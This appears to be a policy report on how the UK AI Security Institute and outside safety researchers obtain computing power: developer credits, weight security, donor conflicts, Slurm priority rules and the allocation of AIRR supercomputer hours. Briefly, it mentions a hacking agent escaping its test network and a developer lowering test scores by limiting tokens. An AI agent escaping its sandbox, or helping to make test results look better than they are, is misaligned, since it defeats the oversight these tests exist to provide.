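A model credit lets its holder use a developer's models without paying, up to a set value. The new AI Biosecurity Lab will receive up to £200 million in credits and other support from OpenAI and Anthropic, and £100 million from the government. According to the government's description of the deal, reprinted in the St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*, OpenAI will provide £100 million in compute and model credits, and Anthropic up to £100 million in model credits along with technical support. Both companies will give the lab "trusted access" to models.

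The laboratory is separate from AISI, and its first job is to help detect outbreaks and develop vaccines and treatments, so none of the £200 million is computing power for AISI. But it does show how much developers are willing to offer. At $1.20 per million tokens, the highest average price implied by AISI's cyber tests, £100 million of credits would buy about 110 trillion tokens. The hypothetical plan would produce only about 635 billion if the institute used all of its computing time to run agents.

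Credits are convenient for inference because they work as soon as the developer opens an account, but they are much less useful for interpretability or for training a model from scratch. Their value in pounds overstates what the developer gives up, because the developer sets the price but pays only the cost of running the model. Credits that expire after a year may be worth little to an institute that has not yet hired researchers to use them.

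### Keeping models and test data secure

An open-weight model is public, but an institute's work on it may be sensitive. A copy with its safeguards removed could help an attacker who lacks the skill to remove them, and so could a list of jailbreaks the developer has not fixed. Tests based on secret knowledge about weapons may need more protection than either, because the questions can reveal which details matter.

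Closed weights would be the most valuable thing an institute could hold, and they could be stolen quickly. The trillion-parameter model in the hosting example takes up 1.05 terabytes, which a thief could copy over a one-gigabit connection in 2.3 hours. If the machine's owner limited outgoing traffic to one megabit per second, the copy would take 97 days, giving security staff much more time to notice. A separate cluster could have a limit that strict, but it would make Isambard-AI almost useless to the university researchers who share it, because they need to download large results.

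A developer can avoid this risk by keeping the weights on its own machines and letting the institute run its experiments there, but the developer may then be able to see the institute's questions. Newer Nvidia chips offer both sides some protection. They can keep data encrypted outside the chip and prove which software is running before either party releases its decryption keys, so the company that runs the data centre cannot easily read the weights or the questions. The chips do not protect against mistakes in the approved software, and the two sides still have to agree on what it may do.

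A cloud company's home country also matters, because American law can oblige an American company to hand over data it controls, even if the data is in Britain. Nvidia's promise to use British partners and data centres should reduce that risk, although a partner with an American parent company might still be exposed.

If an institute tests a hacking agent on a shared machine, the agent might escape its simulated network and reach other researchers' files. Long cyber tests should therefore run on isolated computers. This is much cheaper than isolating a GPU cluster because the simulated networks mostly need ordinary processors.

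| Source | Cost to the institute | Time to first use | Best suited to | Security | If the supplier or budget changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own cluster | About £55,000 per chip over its life, and more for a small cluster | Months for a few servers, about two years for a supercomputer | Steady inference, and training that fits on the cluster | Strongest, if the institute can run it well | The chips keep working while the institute can pay for staff and power |
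| National supercomputer | Free | Hours to weeks, depending on the priority rule | Large training runs and fine-tuning | Good enough for most open-weight work | Ministers can cut the share, and the machine retires after five to six years |
| Rented cloud | About $2.50 per GPU-hour (assumed) | Hours or days with a contract in place, months without one | Sudden inference peaks, and training if enough chips are linked | Depends on the provider and the laws that bind it | Prices can rise, and access ends when the money does |
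| Donated compute | Free | Unknown until the parties agree terms | Research in the donor's chosen field | Depends on the company hosting it | The donor may not renew |
| Developer's credits or hosted access | Free, or a price per token | Days once the developer agrees | Inference on closed models | Weights stay safe, but the developer may see the questions | The developer or its government can stop access at once |
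| Partner country's machine | Staff time or shared results | Probably months | Joint work on open-weight models | Needs an agreement on secrets | A political dispute can end it |

For the hypothetical plan, a sensible mix would be about 20 owned or permanently rented chips for the steady work, a cloud contract for sudden releases, and Isambard-AI for the training runs. The institute could then keep its always-loaded model and smaller projects running if it lost either the cloud contract or access to Isambard-AI.

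### When an interested company pays

A company could make its model look safer by providing few credits for testing it. Scores on AISI's cyber tests rise sharply with the token limit, so paying for only a small number of tokens would produce a lower, more reassuring score, even if nobody at the company intended this and every published number was correct.

The institute can remove this problem by setting the token limit itself and paying for any tokens the developer does not supply. AISI's 355 cyber attempts cost at most about $21,000 per model. Running them on 30 models a year would cost less than £500,000, under 1% of AISI's budget. Other tests would add to the cost, but an institute of AISI's size has little financial reason to let companies pay for tests of their own products.

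Larger donations create a different pressure. The AI Biosecurity Lab may get two-thirds of its initial support from two companies whose models could also increase biological risks. If its researchers found that one of those models gave dangerous help, publishing the finding might jeopardize the next round of credits. The researchers could worry about this even if nobody at the company threatened them.

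Donors can also influence which research gets done. Nvidia's programme will include work with its own security products, OpenShell and Sentry. Researchers might find flaws in them, but someone should also pay for comparisons with rival products. Nvidia has less reason to fund research that might support limits on how many chips an AI company can use, because it sells chips.

Staff also move between the companies and the state. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the government has recruited former OpenAI and Google employees to AISI. In *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab*, Reid (2026) quotes Matt Clifford, previously the Prime Minister's AI adviser and now the head of international affairs at Anthropic, praising the new laboratory on the company's behalf. A testing body needs people who know how companies build models. These moves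 are not evidence of wrongdoing, but they make it harder for Britain to persuade other countries that it is the "honest broker" Reid says it is trying to be.

The government's main safeguards for the biosecurity laboratory are its status as an independent non-profit organisation and a scientific advisory committee. The government also wants philanthropists to contribute, which would make the laboratory less dependent on the two companies. The St Kitts Nevis Observer gives no details of how the committee will work. A committee can protect the quality of the research, but it cannot replace credits that a company withdraws. A contract could do more by fixing the credits for several years and giving the company no right to choose projects or delay publication. Publishing it would let outsiders check those terms. Nvidia and the British government have not settled the terms of their agreement,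 so they could still include similar conditions.

The best argument for accepting this help is that refusing it would mean less safety research. Replacing Nvidia's donation would cost the government about £38 million a year, or 63% of AISI's budget before the new money. Much of the research would also involve no serious conflict of interest. A university team that uses Nvidia's donation to study why a Chinese open-weight model deceives its users has little reason to soften its findings for Nvidia.

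That argument is convincing for general research but weak for tests of a donor's own products, because the institute can afford to pay for those tests itself. A reasonable rule would be to accept donated computing for research under published terms and to use public money for any test whose result could hurt the donor.

### How other countries supply their institutes

The American centre can also rent computing power cheaply, and did so to test DeepSeek V4. But its yearly budget is only $10 million, and the hypothetical plan would cost a tenth of that. The US government owns far more powerful machines, including El Capitan, but national laboratories run them for other purposes. The centre does not appear to have published anything showing that it has a right to a share of them.

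Canada's institute has a similar problem, since the plan would take around 14% of its budget of about US$7 million a year. Some of the government and university researchers it relies on may bring their own computing time. The institute does not appear to have published a separate figure for compute.

Japan has a large public supercomputer for AI, ABCI 3.0, which opened in January 2025 with about 6,000 Nvidia H200 chips. A national research institute runs it, and there seems to be no published share of its computing time for the AI Safety Institute. That matters less while the safety institute's staff mainly write guidance on testing. If they began to host large open-weight models, they would need an agreement with ABCI's operators or money to rent computing power.

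India's institute relies on universities and other partners to carry out its projects. The government's IndiaAI Mission could help these partners directly, because it subsidises chips that private companies supply. In 2025 it offered the chips to researchers and start-ups for about 65 rupees an hour, less than $1. This avoids the wait for a new national machine, but the partners would have to share the chips with start-ups, and India does not appear to have published any policy giving safety work priority.

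The European Union has put more effort into legal powers. Under its AI Act, the European Commission can require a developer to give it access to a general-purpose model for evaluation, and can appoint independent experts to evaluate it. The Commission's AI Office can therefore test a closed model on the developer's chips without relying on goodwill. It would still need computing power to test open-weight models and run its own training experiments. The EU helps pay for a network of public supercomputers, but the AI Office does not appear to have announced that any share of them is reserved for its use.

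## Writing the priority rule for a shared machine

The hypothetical institute would do its larger training runs on Isambard-AI, which had close to 4,000 users in its first year, according to the University of Bristol's *One year of Isambard-AI, the UK's fastest AI supercomputer*. "Priority access" to such a busy machine could mean chips reserved for the institute, a place at the front of the queue, the right to interrupt other users' jobs, a yearly budget of GPU-hours, or sole use of the machine for a few weeks. Ministers could keep their promise with any of these. But with only a budget, the institute might wait days to start an urgent test, and if it had only reserved chips, they might sit idle for months.

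### A higher place in the queue

To run a program on a supercomputer, a user submits a job, which states how many chips the program needs and the longest it may run. The scheduler, the software that assigns jobs to chips, holds the job until enough chips are free. Isambard-AI uses Slurm, a common scheduler. TU Delft's *Priorities, Partitions, Quality of Service & Reservations* gives the order in which Slurm checks waiting jobs. Jobs that can interrupt others come first, followed by jobs with a reservation and then jobs sent to a favoured group of nodes. Slurm ranks the rest by a priority score, which the machine's operator can raise for chosen users.

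A higher score doesn't free any chips, so even the job at the front has to wait for other jobs to finish. On Isambard-AI that wait should be short, because BriCS, the University of Bristol centre that runs the machine, makes users split work longer than 24 hours into a sequence of jobs. Suppose that every chip is busy with a 24-hour job and that the jobs' start times are evenly spread. Chips then come free at a rate of

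$$\frac{5{,}448}{24} = 227 \text{ per hour}.$$

A job at the front of the queue would wait about 17 minutes for 64 chips and about two and a quarter hours for 512. The wait would be shorter if some of the other jobs were shorter. First place in the queue would therefore be enough for most of the institute's urgent tests.

First place in the queue also helps with long training runs. A two-week run on 512 chips has to be split into 14 consecutive jobs, and without priority each one could wait behind other users. Thirteen waits of 12 hours would add six and a half days. With priority, each job could use the chips the previous one had just released.

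This form of priority fails if too many users have it, or if the institute uses it for work that could wait. It also weakens as jobs that never end take up more of the machine. BriCS is preparing an inference service, which will give users direct access to AI models and will probably need some chips all the time. If permanent services took half of Isambard-AI, the waits above would double.

An operator can limit the harm to other users by attaching conditions to priority access. KIR ResComp's *Using GPUs* describes a medical research cluster in Oxford that gives the biggest priority boost to jobs of under 4 hours, a smaller one to jobs of up to 24 hours and none to 60-hour jobs. A safety institute could similarly accept priority only for jobs below a certain size.

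### The right to interrupt other jobs

Slurm can also stop a running job to make room for a more important one. According to SchedMD's *Preemption*, the operator can set Slurm to cancel the interrupted job, put it back in the queue, or pause it until the urgent job finishes. Pausing seems least disruptive to the interrupted job, but a paused AI job usually leaves its model in the GPU's memory, and the urgent job may need that space.

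The German physics laboratory DESY ranks several groups of users by whose jobs they can interrupt. DESY's *Preemption* lists rules that let one group at an X-ray laser end a second group's jobs, and let the second group end the jobs of guests and general users. Britain would need a similar ranking if both AISI and the Sovereign AI companies could interrupt other people's work, because otherwise it would be unclear which had to give way to the other.

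On Isambard-AI, interrupting other users' jobs would get the institute 64 chips only about 17 minutes sooner than putting it first in the queue, and someone else could lose most of a day's work. Interruption is more useful for reclaiming chips that the institute has lent to other users, or for an urgent job that needs a large part of the machine.

The choice of which jobs to stop also matters. Under one setting that SchedMD describes, Slurm interrupts smaller jobs first. This protects large training runs but puts more of the burden on newcomers with small awards. Stopping the most recently started jobs would usually be fairer and waste less computing time, since those jobs have done the least work.

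### Reserved chips

The operator can reserve particular nodes for the institute's jobs. This suits a model that has to stay loaded all year, and sensitive work that the operator wants to keep on separate nodes. BriCS's *Job scheduling* shows that Isambard-AI already has a small reservation for interactive sessions, in which a researcher types commands and sees the results straight away. Each user can run only one session at a time.

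A reserved share can leave chips idle at some times and still be too small at others. If the institute reserves 20 chips for its steady work, it still has to queue for another 44 when it needs 64 to test a new model. If it reserves enough for its largest training runs, most of those chips will be idle for most of the year.

### A yearly budget of GPU-hours

With a budget of hours, the institute can run any mix of jobs until the hours run out. Budgets are easy to audit and suit research that can wait, but they give the holder no claim to chips on a particular day. Isambard-AI already rations its time this way, in node-hours, each worth four GPU-hours. According to BriCS's *How Isambard works*, a job cannot start unless the project has enough hours left to cover the full time requested. If the hours run out during a job, the job continues. Any hours left at the end of a project expire.

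That last rule could cause trouble for an institute that saves hours for model releases it cannot predict. Suppose that it has a tenth of Isambard-AI's yearly hours and still has half of them with 30 days to go. To use them all, it would need

$$\frac{2{,}390{,}000}{30 \times 24} \approx 3{,}300 \text{ chips}$$

running without a break, or about 61% of the machine. The institute would have to give up hours it had been right to save, or crowd out everyone else for a month on work that it might not need.

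### The whole machine for a short time

A tenth of Isambard-AI's yearly hours could also be used as 36.5 days on all of its chips. That is long enough for about a third of the computation that Epoch AI estimates went into GPT-4, or for several training runs of models with 100 billion parameters. No other form of priority would let the institute run experiments that large, but almost everyone else would have to stop using the machine during that time.

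Clearing the machine takes time too. If the scheduler stops starting new jobs and waits for the 24-hour jobs to finish, the chips that come free early stand idle until the last ones do. The cost is about

$$\frac{5{,}448 \times 24}{2} \approx 65{,}000 \text{ GPU-hours}.$$

Short jobs could fill some of the gaps. The loss is only 1.4% of the hours the institute would use for a single block of 36.5 days, but 16% for twelve blocks of about three days. Whole-machine periods are therefore a poor way to run frequent small jobs. They are also no use for urgent tests, because a developer will not time its release to fit a booking made months earlier.

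### What an idle reserve costs

A reserved tenth of Isambard-AI is about 545 chips, or 4.8 million GPU-hours a year. If the institute uses them half the time, about 2.4 million hours go unused, which would cover about 240 of the 10,000-hour awards that newcomers can apply for. The hypothetical plan would use only about a twelfth of the reserve, so assuming half of it is used is generous.

The operator can recover most of this time by lending idle chips to others. North Carolina State University does this with nodes that research groups have paid for. According to its *Slurm Partitions and Resources*, other users can run jobs of up to two hours on these nodes when they are idle, or longer jobs if they accept interruption. The two-hour limit protects borrowers from losing work, but the owners may have to wait that long to get all their chips back.

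Interruption costs borrowers the work they have done since they last saved it, plus the time needed to restart. King's College London tells researchers in its King's College London's *Scheduler policy* that PyTorch and TensorFlow, two of the main programs for training AI models, can save a job's progress and resume it later, but that some other programs cannot. The cost to borrowers over a year is

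$$\text{chips} \times \text{interruptions} \times \left(\frac{\text{hours between saves}}{2} + \text{hours to restart}\right).$$

The table assumes that the institute reclaims all 545 chips 100 times a year, or about twice a week, and that a restart takes 15 minutes. If borrowers save their work every hour, they lose about 41,000 GPU-hours a year, including restarts. If they run 24-hour jobs that cannot save, they lose an average of 12 hours' work each time, which brings the total to about 668,000 GPU-hours a year, including restarts. The table also assumes that the scheduler cannot find a suitable job for 5% of the idle time.

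| Use of the idle chips | GPU-hours recovered | GPU-hours still lost | Small awards this would have covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody else may use them | 0 | 2.39 million | 239 |
| Others use them and save every hour | 2.23 million | 0.16 million | 16 |
| Others use them but cannot save | 1.60 million | 0.79 million | 79 |

Lending recovers 93% of the idle time if borrowers save their work every hour and 67% if they cannot save. The operator should offer the chips first to borrowers whose software can save and resume. It should also refund the hours borrowers lose, so that their budgets are not charged for work they never finished.

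Even with refunds, borrowers cannot be sure when their jobs will finish, which is a problem for a student with a conference deadline. Lending also makes security harder, because the operator has to clear the previous user's data from each node before handing it over. An institute that works with secret test questions might reasonably refuse to lend a few nodes, but that would not justify keeping 545 chips to itself.

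### The British promise from 2023 to 2025

In *Technology Secretary announces investment boost making British AI supercomputing 30 times more*, a UK government press release of 1 November 2023, ministers tripled the AIRR's funding to £300 million and promised the Frontier AI Taskforce "priority access" to its machines. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute the next day. Ministers extended the promise to the institute in the government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* and in the founding document it presented to Parliament. None of these documents specifies the amount or form of this priority.

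Two documents about Isambard-AI are no more precise. The machine's grant schedule, which starts in October 2023, lists the taskforce among the public bodies it should support, alongside universities and non-profit researchers, but gives the taskforce no priority over them. A design slide in *DRI Cybersecurity Workshop* (2024) lists the institute separately from the government's allocation schemes and from the shares for the University of Bristol and "NCC", probably the National Composites Centre. The designers seem to have expected the institute to have its own access to Isambard-AI, but the slide does not give the size of its share.

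In August 2024 the new Labour government shelved £1.3 billion of planned computing projects, including £800 million for a supercomputer in Edinburgh and £500 million for the AIRR, according to BBC News' *Government shelves £1.3bn UK tech and AI plans*. DSIT said the previous government had promised the money without putting it in the department's budget. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, told a parliamentary committee that the Edinburgh project "did not exist in the first place", as Times Higher Education's *Kyle* (2024) reports. The Conservatives replied that officials had expected the department to underspend that year.

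The institute kept its access to Isambard-AI because the government did not cut the £300 million already committed to the AIRR, according to City AM's *Government cancels £1.3bn in AI funding as spending cuts bite*. But the institute lost the prospect of priority on much larger machines.

On its website, AISI claims priority access to over £1.5 billion of compute in the AIRR and the "exascale supercomputing programme". The 2023 plans came to £1.6 billion, so the figure may date from before most of them were shelved. It could also refer to the 2025 replacement plans, which include over £1 billion for the AIRR and up to £750 million for a new Edinburgh machine. Either way, the figure is the cost of machines that AISI would share with thousands of other people, so it does not show how much machine time AISI can use.

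### What Action 5 guarantees

Action 5 of the UK government's Compute Roadmap of July 2025 promises "dedicated compute access" for AISI and the Sovereign AI Unit. It creates a separate track for each body and commits to "sustained capacity". Each body decides how to divide its capacity among projects, so AISI's researchers should not have to compete in the open calls.

"Dedicated" could mean reserved chips, a budget of hours or both. The roadmap is slightly clearer about the Sovereign AI Unit, since Action 10 mentions its "reserved allocation". It gives no number of chips or GPU-hours, no percentage and no maximum waiting time for AISI. Ministers repeated the promise of dedicated access in a written statement to the UK Parliament, again with no amount.

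Action 4 may offer AISI another route. It allows the government to use the AIRR quickly in a crisis, including "security scenarios". A dangerous open-weight model might qualify, but the roadmap does not explain who can declare a crisis or whether other users' jobs would have to stop.

Neither the government nor AISI appears to have published AISI's share of the AIRR or the hours it has used. The two published studies run on Isambard-AI with AISI show only that AISI has used the machine. Without these figures, outsiders cannot tell whether AISI has too little computing power for its work or leaves a large reserve idle. They also cannot tell whether AISI lost any capacity when the government doubled the start-ups' allocation in June 2026, or how much it will gain from the planned expansion of the AIRR.

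Some secrecy is defensible, because a sudden rise in AISI's use could reveal that it had begun testing a particular model. A yearly total published a few months late would not reveal this. Under the roadmap, both bodies are also expected to remain accountable for how they use their computing power, which is difficult if nobody outside government knows how much they have.

### Who gives up the hours

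The start-ups are AISI's most obvious rivals for capacity. In three months, Sovereign AI received requests that together exceeded the machine's yearly capacity. The average request was for about 335,000 GPU-hours, not much less than the hypothetical institute's plan for a whole year. The University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund* gives a limit of 1 million GPU-hours per company, so 48 companies at that limit would use more than the machine can supply in a year.

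More is public about the start-ups' share than about AISI's. Digital Watch's *UK opens supercomputing access to boost AI startups* put the value of their access at about £20 million a year when the scheme opened. At Isambard-AI's cost of £1.15 per GPU-hour, that would be 17 million hours, or 36% of the machine. At the assumed rental price of $2.50, it would be 11 million hours, or 22%. Doubling the allocation would raise those shares to 73% and 45%. These estimates are rough, because Digital Watch does not explain how the £20 million was worked out and the companies may also use the Cambridge machine. But they suggest that academics may lose more computing time to the Sovereign AI companies than to AISI.

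Other researchers also need time on Isambard-AI, and every open call has had more requests than it could meet. According to Hansard, a minister said in February 2026 that more than 350 projects were running on the machine. If 350 projects shared it equally, each would get about 136,000 GPU-hours a year. Reserving a tenth of the machine for the institute, with nobody else able to use it, would displace 35 average projects, while a budget of 400,000 GPU-hours would displace about three. The form of priority can therefore matter more to other users than whether the institute has priority at all.

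The projects on Isambard-AI range from research into the early stages of Alzheimer's disease to a system that spots illness in dairy cattle. If reviewers rank applications well, a smaller open call mainly hurts the lowest-ranked projects, so AISI's work should be compared with those rather than with the most moving ones. Interruptions, however, can affect any running project, whatever its quality.

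An academic could object that AISI has money to rent chips and most universities do not. This is a strong objection to using priority for everyday work, since renting chips for the whole hypothetical plan would cost only about £750,000. It is weaker for large training runs, because hundreds of linked chips are hard to rent for only two weeks.

Another objection is that AISI gets its time without competing for it. Scientific review would be too slow for a model whose weights will be public in eleven days, and reviewers could not see secret test questions. But much of AISI's research is neither urgent nor secret. For example, the study of malicious training documents had no release date and would probably have done well in an open competition. AISI could reply that a few months' delay matters more in AI safety than in most fields because the models change so quickly.

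Other users may also doubt that time on the machine is allocated neutrally. ITPro's *Inside Isambard-AI* reported that DSIT would decide who got time, and DSIT was also the parent department of both AISI and the Sovereign AI Unit. That does not mean its decisions were unfair, but a researcher who loses time to either body has good reason to want the rule in writing. Sovereign AI has been more open than AISI about how it chooses projects. The UK government's *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity* (2025) invited researchers to apply and listed the unit's priority areas, such as new materials and defence.

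The government's general reply is that a full machine isn't the goal, and its roadmap criticises older allocation systems for keeping machines busy at the expense of results. Leaving a few chips idle may be worthwhile if it lets AISI find a serious danger several days earlier, but this does not justify idling chips that others could use until AISI needs them.

### Clauses for a sound rule

A good rule for the hypothetical institute would give it a modest computing budget and first place in the queue for urgent tests. It would not need a large reserve. The table gives example figures for Isambard-AI. The 500,000 GPU-hours in the first row are about 1% of the machine's yearly capacity.

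| Clause | Example | Problem it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly budget | 400,000 GPU-hours for planned work and 100,000 for unexpected tests | A claim with no upper limit |
| Urgent tests | First place in the queue for up to 64 chips, only for newly released models | Routine work going ahead of everyone else's |
| Large jobs | Up to 512 chips for two weeks, booked a month ahead | Sudden disruption to other projects |
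| Interruption | Only after an urgent test has waited an hour, with ten minutes' warning and a refund of lost hours | A day's lost work to save the institute a few minutes |
| Idle reserved chips | Other users may borrow them, except for a few secure nodes | Waste |
| Unused hours | Planned hours return to other users each quarter, and emergency hours last all year | A rush at the end of the year |
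| Rival claims | An official outside both bodies decides between AISI and the Sovereign AI companies | Two users with first place |
| Machine's retirement | The same amount of computation on the next machine | A promise that ends with Isambard-AI |
| Publication | Yearly figures for hours used, waiting times and interruptions | Shares that outsiders cannot check |

The rule should also exempt urgent tests from job limits that would slow them down. On Isambard-AI, a user can have at most 256 jobs running and 512 running or waiting, and the system immediately rejects any more. An institute that splits a test into a thousand small jobs could hit those limits even if it were first in the queue. BriCS could raise the limits for an urgent test, or the institute could combine the small jobs into larger ones. Ideally, they would rehearse this before a real release, using a model that is already public.

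### Signs that the rule is not working

Waiting times are the simplest check. If urgent tests regularly wait more than an hour, the institute's place in the queue is too low or too much of the machine is taken up by permanent services. If urgent tests almost never wait but other users keep losing work, the institute is probably interrupting jobs when it could let them finish.

Job records can also reveal problems. The hypothetical plan includes six urgent tests a year. If the institute marked sixty jobs as urgent in a year, either far more models would be coming out than it expected or its staff would be using the label to skip the queue. A surge in use just before hours expire suggests that staff are running jobs to protect next year's budget. If few people borrow the idle chips, interruptions may be too frequent for borrowing to be worthwhile.

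Low use is harder to interpret, because the institute may need less computing power than it asked for, or its staff may have given up on a machine that takes too long to access or is too difficult to use. Its cloud bills would help distinguish the two. If the institute has thousands of unused hours on Isambard-AI and is still paying to rent similar chips, the problem is probably the priority rule or the machine, and a larger share would not fix it.

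## Sharing public machines among outside safety researchers

Priority access helps AISI's staff and the partners they choose. Other safety researchers, such as a university team studying why models deceive their users, have to apply for time on the AIRR alongside everyone else. They often need the public machines more than AISI does, because few university groups can afford to rent enough chips.

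### The open routes to the AIRR

UKRI runs the open competitions with BIST, the department responsible for the AIRR. Two of the five routes were still open in late 2026.

| Route | GPU-hours per project | Time to use them | Who judges proposals | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Up to 10,000 | 3 months | UKRI and BIST staff | Open |
| Rapid Access (small and medium-sized businesses only) | Up to 20,000 | 3 months | UKRI and BIST staff | Open |
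| Innovator | 50,000 to 150,000 | 6 months | Other applicants | Closed in January 2026 |
| AI for Science | 200,000 to 1,000,000 | 6 months | Two appointed experts | Closed in December 2025 |
| AI Open Access | 50,000 to 1,400,000 | 6 or 12 months | Other applicants | Closed in July 2026 |

More large calls seem likely, since UKRI and the government presented AI for Science as the first of a series. Until one opens, an academic who needs more than a Gateway award has few options. Gateway users who have used over 90% of their hours can ask for 50% more, which raises the limit to 15,000. Training one model at each of 1, 3 and 10 billion parameters takes about 9,100 GPU-hours, which would fit within a Gateway award. Adding a clean comparison run at each size doubles that to 18,200, which is too much for Gateway but far below the 50,000 minimum of the larger routes. A team could apply to Gateway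 twice, but each application has to stand on its own.

The larger calls also had fixed budgets. *AI open access call* lists a total of up to 8 million GPU-hours, about 17% of what Isambard-AI can supply in a year. That would cover 160 projects of the smallest size or five of the largest.

### From application to final report

An applicant submits a proposal through an online portal, and UKRI checks whether the applicant is eligible. Project leads need a contract with an organisation, so an independent researcher cannot lead a project alone. On the larger routes, academic leads must also be lecturers or the equivalent, so a doctoral student needs a supervisor to lead the application. Gateway does not have this rule.

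Small non-profit groups face another obstacle. Under British subsidy rules, computing time can make up only part of the cost of a non-academic organisation's applied research. For a small organisation the limit is 70% for industrial research and 45% for experimental development, which is closer to making a product. Suppose that such a group wins 100,000 GPU-hours and the government values them at Isambard-AI's cost of £1.15 each. The group would have to find at least

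$$\frac{£115{,}000}{0.7} - £115{,}000 \approx £49{,}000$$

for the rest of an industrial research project, or about £141,000 for experimental development. A university does not have to meet these limits.

As part of the technical check for the Innovator route, UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Dawn AIRR supercomputers* asked applicants to have used a smaller award first. Those who had not done so got a one-month trial, and UKRI withheld the rest of their hours until they showed that the work was feasible and could scale up. One suggested sign of this was having used 10,000 GPU-hours. This catches teams that cannot get their software running, but a team could pass by wasting those hours on a badly written program. A better test would require a completed pilot and measure how well the program used the chips.

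Staff judge the smallest requests quickly. UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers* estimates one month from a Gateway application to first use of the machine, and sets a target of two weeks at most for Rapid Access. Even AI Open Access, with full review, allowed projects to start 38 days after the closing date. Those waits are tolerable for most research on open-weight models, which are already a few months behind the frontier, but a researcher who has just missed a fixed deadline may wait far longer.

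Reviewers for the larger routes put each proposal in one of three tiers. UKRI and BIST allocate hours to the top tier first, then draw lots in the middle tier until the hours run out. If applicants in the top tier request more hours than are available, the two bodies can draw lots there too. Gateway uses the same tiers but gives first-time users priority in the top one.

Winners cannot significantly delay their start dates, and those on AI Open Access have usage quotas to prevent a rush at the end. UKRI and BIST can pause any of the larger projects for "high priority projects and urgent national requirements", giving as much notice as possible. An outside safety researcher could therefore lose computing time to AISI under its priority rule, even if both were studying the same model.

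BIST's cloud pilot for small and medium-sized businesses, which closed in July 2026, has the clearest reporting arrangements. *Cloud access call* offered about 20 projects up to £400,000 of cloud credits each and asked successful and unsuccessful applicants to take part in surveys and interviews. Including unsuccessful applicants is unusual and gives BIST a way to find out what companies would have done without the credits.

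### Applying for safety research when no call names it

Both science calls, AI for Science and AI Open Access, list materials, fusion, medicine, engineering biology, quantum technology and AI for scientific discovery as priority areas, but not AI safety. techUK explains that the government's 2025 roadmap introduced an allocation model to direct compute towards national research priorities.

Safety researchers can still apply, but they have to present their work as something other than safety research. AI for scientific discovery includes "development of novel algorithms and software tools", which could cover a new method for finding deception inside a model. But reviewers score each proposal on how well it fits the priority areas, and they could reasonably prefer a fusion project to an equally good safety project because fusion is a priority area.

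The Innovator call had no such list. Its aims included work that would "expand AI capabilities", which is a poor fit for some safety research. Rapid Access supports early-stage product development by small and medium-sized businesses, so it could help a start-up building testing software but not a university group.

Gateway is the best fit for safety research of the five routes. Its suggested topics include algorithms that resist attack, explain their decisions or detect bias, which could cover much of interpretability and research on safeguards. But Gateway's awards are the smallest, and its 10,000 hours cover only one training run at 10 billion parameters.

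Adding AI safety to the next large call would be an easy improvement because Isambard-AI's grant terms already allow research on frontier risks.

### A separate safety call or open competition

If the organiser holds a separate call for safety research, it guarantees those researchers a fixed number of computing hours and compares their proposals with one another. In an open competition, it can give the hours to whichever field has the best proposals that year. A separate call could fund weak projects if few people apply, and it would tempt researchers in nearby fields to relabel their work as safety research. Reviewers in an open competition have no obvious way to compare a better fusion model with a better lie detector for AI models.

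UKRI could get most of the advantages of both with its existing system. For AI Open Access, it divided applicants into review pools and gave each pool its own share of the hours. It could create a pool for safety research, set a minimum quality for awards and return any unused hours to the other pools.

The reviewers in these pools are also applicants. Each one reviews up to five proposals from a different pool, so a harsh score cannot improve the reviewer's own chances. Any applicant who misses the review deadline is disqualified. This system can easily handle a large number of proposals, since every new applicant is also a new reviewer. It is less suitable for safety research, because a materials scientist may not know whether a proposed test for deception is original. It also raises confidentiality concerns, because a proposal to study how attackers strip a model's safeguards may have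 to describe the attack, and the other applicants can include companies.

A safety call could instead have appointed experts or a programme director choose the projects. A director can build a balanced set and approve an urgent project within days. But a director could also favour their own theories when deciding which approaches get tested, a serious risk in a field where nobody knows what will work. A small expert panel seems safer for allocating most of the computing hours, with a director choosing a few urgent projects.

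### Computing time, money and engineers

AIRR awards come without money, so a team that wins a million GPU-hours may lack the staff to use them. UKRI has avoided this problem for the winners of one fellowship scheme. Its *Turing AI Pioneer Interdisciplinary Fellowships EOI for AI Research Resource* offers them dedicated AIRR time, starting with a 10,000-hour Gateway award that lets them fix technical problems before the fellowship begins.

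Engineers may be as useful as money. SHAREing's *Discussion with AI community on barrier to adopting large shared resources* reports that AI researchers make surprisingly little use of large shared machines and often prefer to buy weaker hardware of their own. One suggested reason is that chip makers' training material is written for users who have full control of a machine nobody else is using. The evidence is anecdotal, but it fits the decision to offer software engineers to projects in the cloud pilot.

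If an engineer helps a team go from 20% to 40% of its chips' peak speed, a 250,000 GPU-hour award does twice as much computation. Without the improvement, the team would need another 250,000 GPU-hours to do the same work, which would cost the public about £290,000 on Isambard-AI. That is more than an engineer's yearly salary, though not every project has so much room for improvement.

### Dividing 5 million GPU-hours

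Suppose UKRI opens a call for AI safety proposals with 5 million GPU-hours to allocate, about a tenth of Isambard-AI's yearly capacity. Researchers submit 20 proposals requesting a total of 9 million GPU-hours, and a panel sorts the proposals into three tiers.

| Tier | Requests | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | One of 1,200,000, two of 600,000, three of 300,000 and one of 200,000 | 3.5 million | All get their full request |
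| Middle | One of 1,000,000 and six of 250,000 | 2.5 million | A lottery for the remaining 1.5 million |
| Bottom | Six proposals of various sizes | 3 million | No award |

UKRI could avoid a lottery by giving every project in the middle tier 60% of its request. The smaller projects could probably manage with 150,000 hours each. But if the large one is a single training run at 100 billion parameters, it would take about 830,000 hours before any allowance for failures, and the team could not finish it with 600,000. Applicants would also learn to ask for two-thirds more than they need.

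The simplest lottery puts the seven proposals in a random order and funds each one that still fits. This is unfair to the large project, which fits only if no more than two of the small ones come before it. The number of small projects ahead of it is equally likely to be anything from zero to six, so its chance is

$$\frac{3}{7} \approx 43\%.$$

If the large project wins, there is room for two of the six small ones. If it loses, all six win. Each small project's chance is therefore

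$$\frac{3}{7} \times \frac{2}{6} + \frac{4}{7} \times 1 = \frac{5}{7} \approx 71\%.$$

UKRI could make the chances equal by drawing for the large project separately. There are enough hours for 60% of what the middle tier requested, so the large project should have a 60% chance. The small projects then draw for whatever is left, and each has a chance of

$$0.6 \times \frac{2}{6} + 0.4 \times 1 = 60\%.$$

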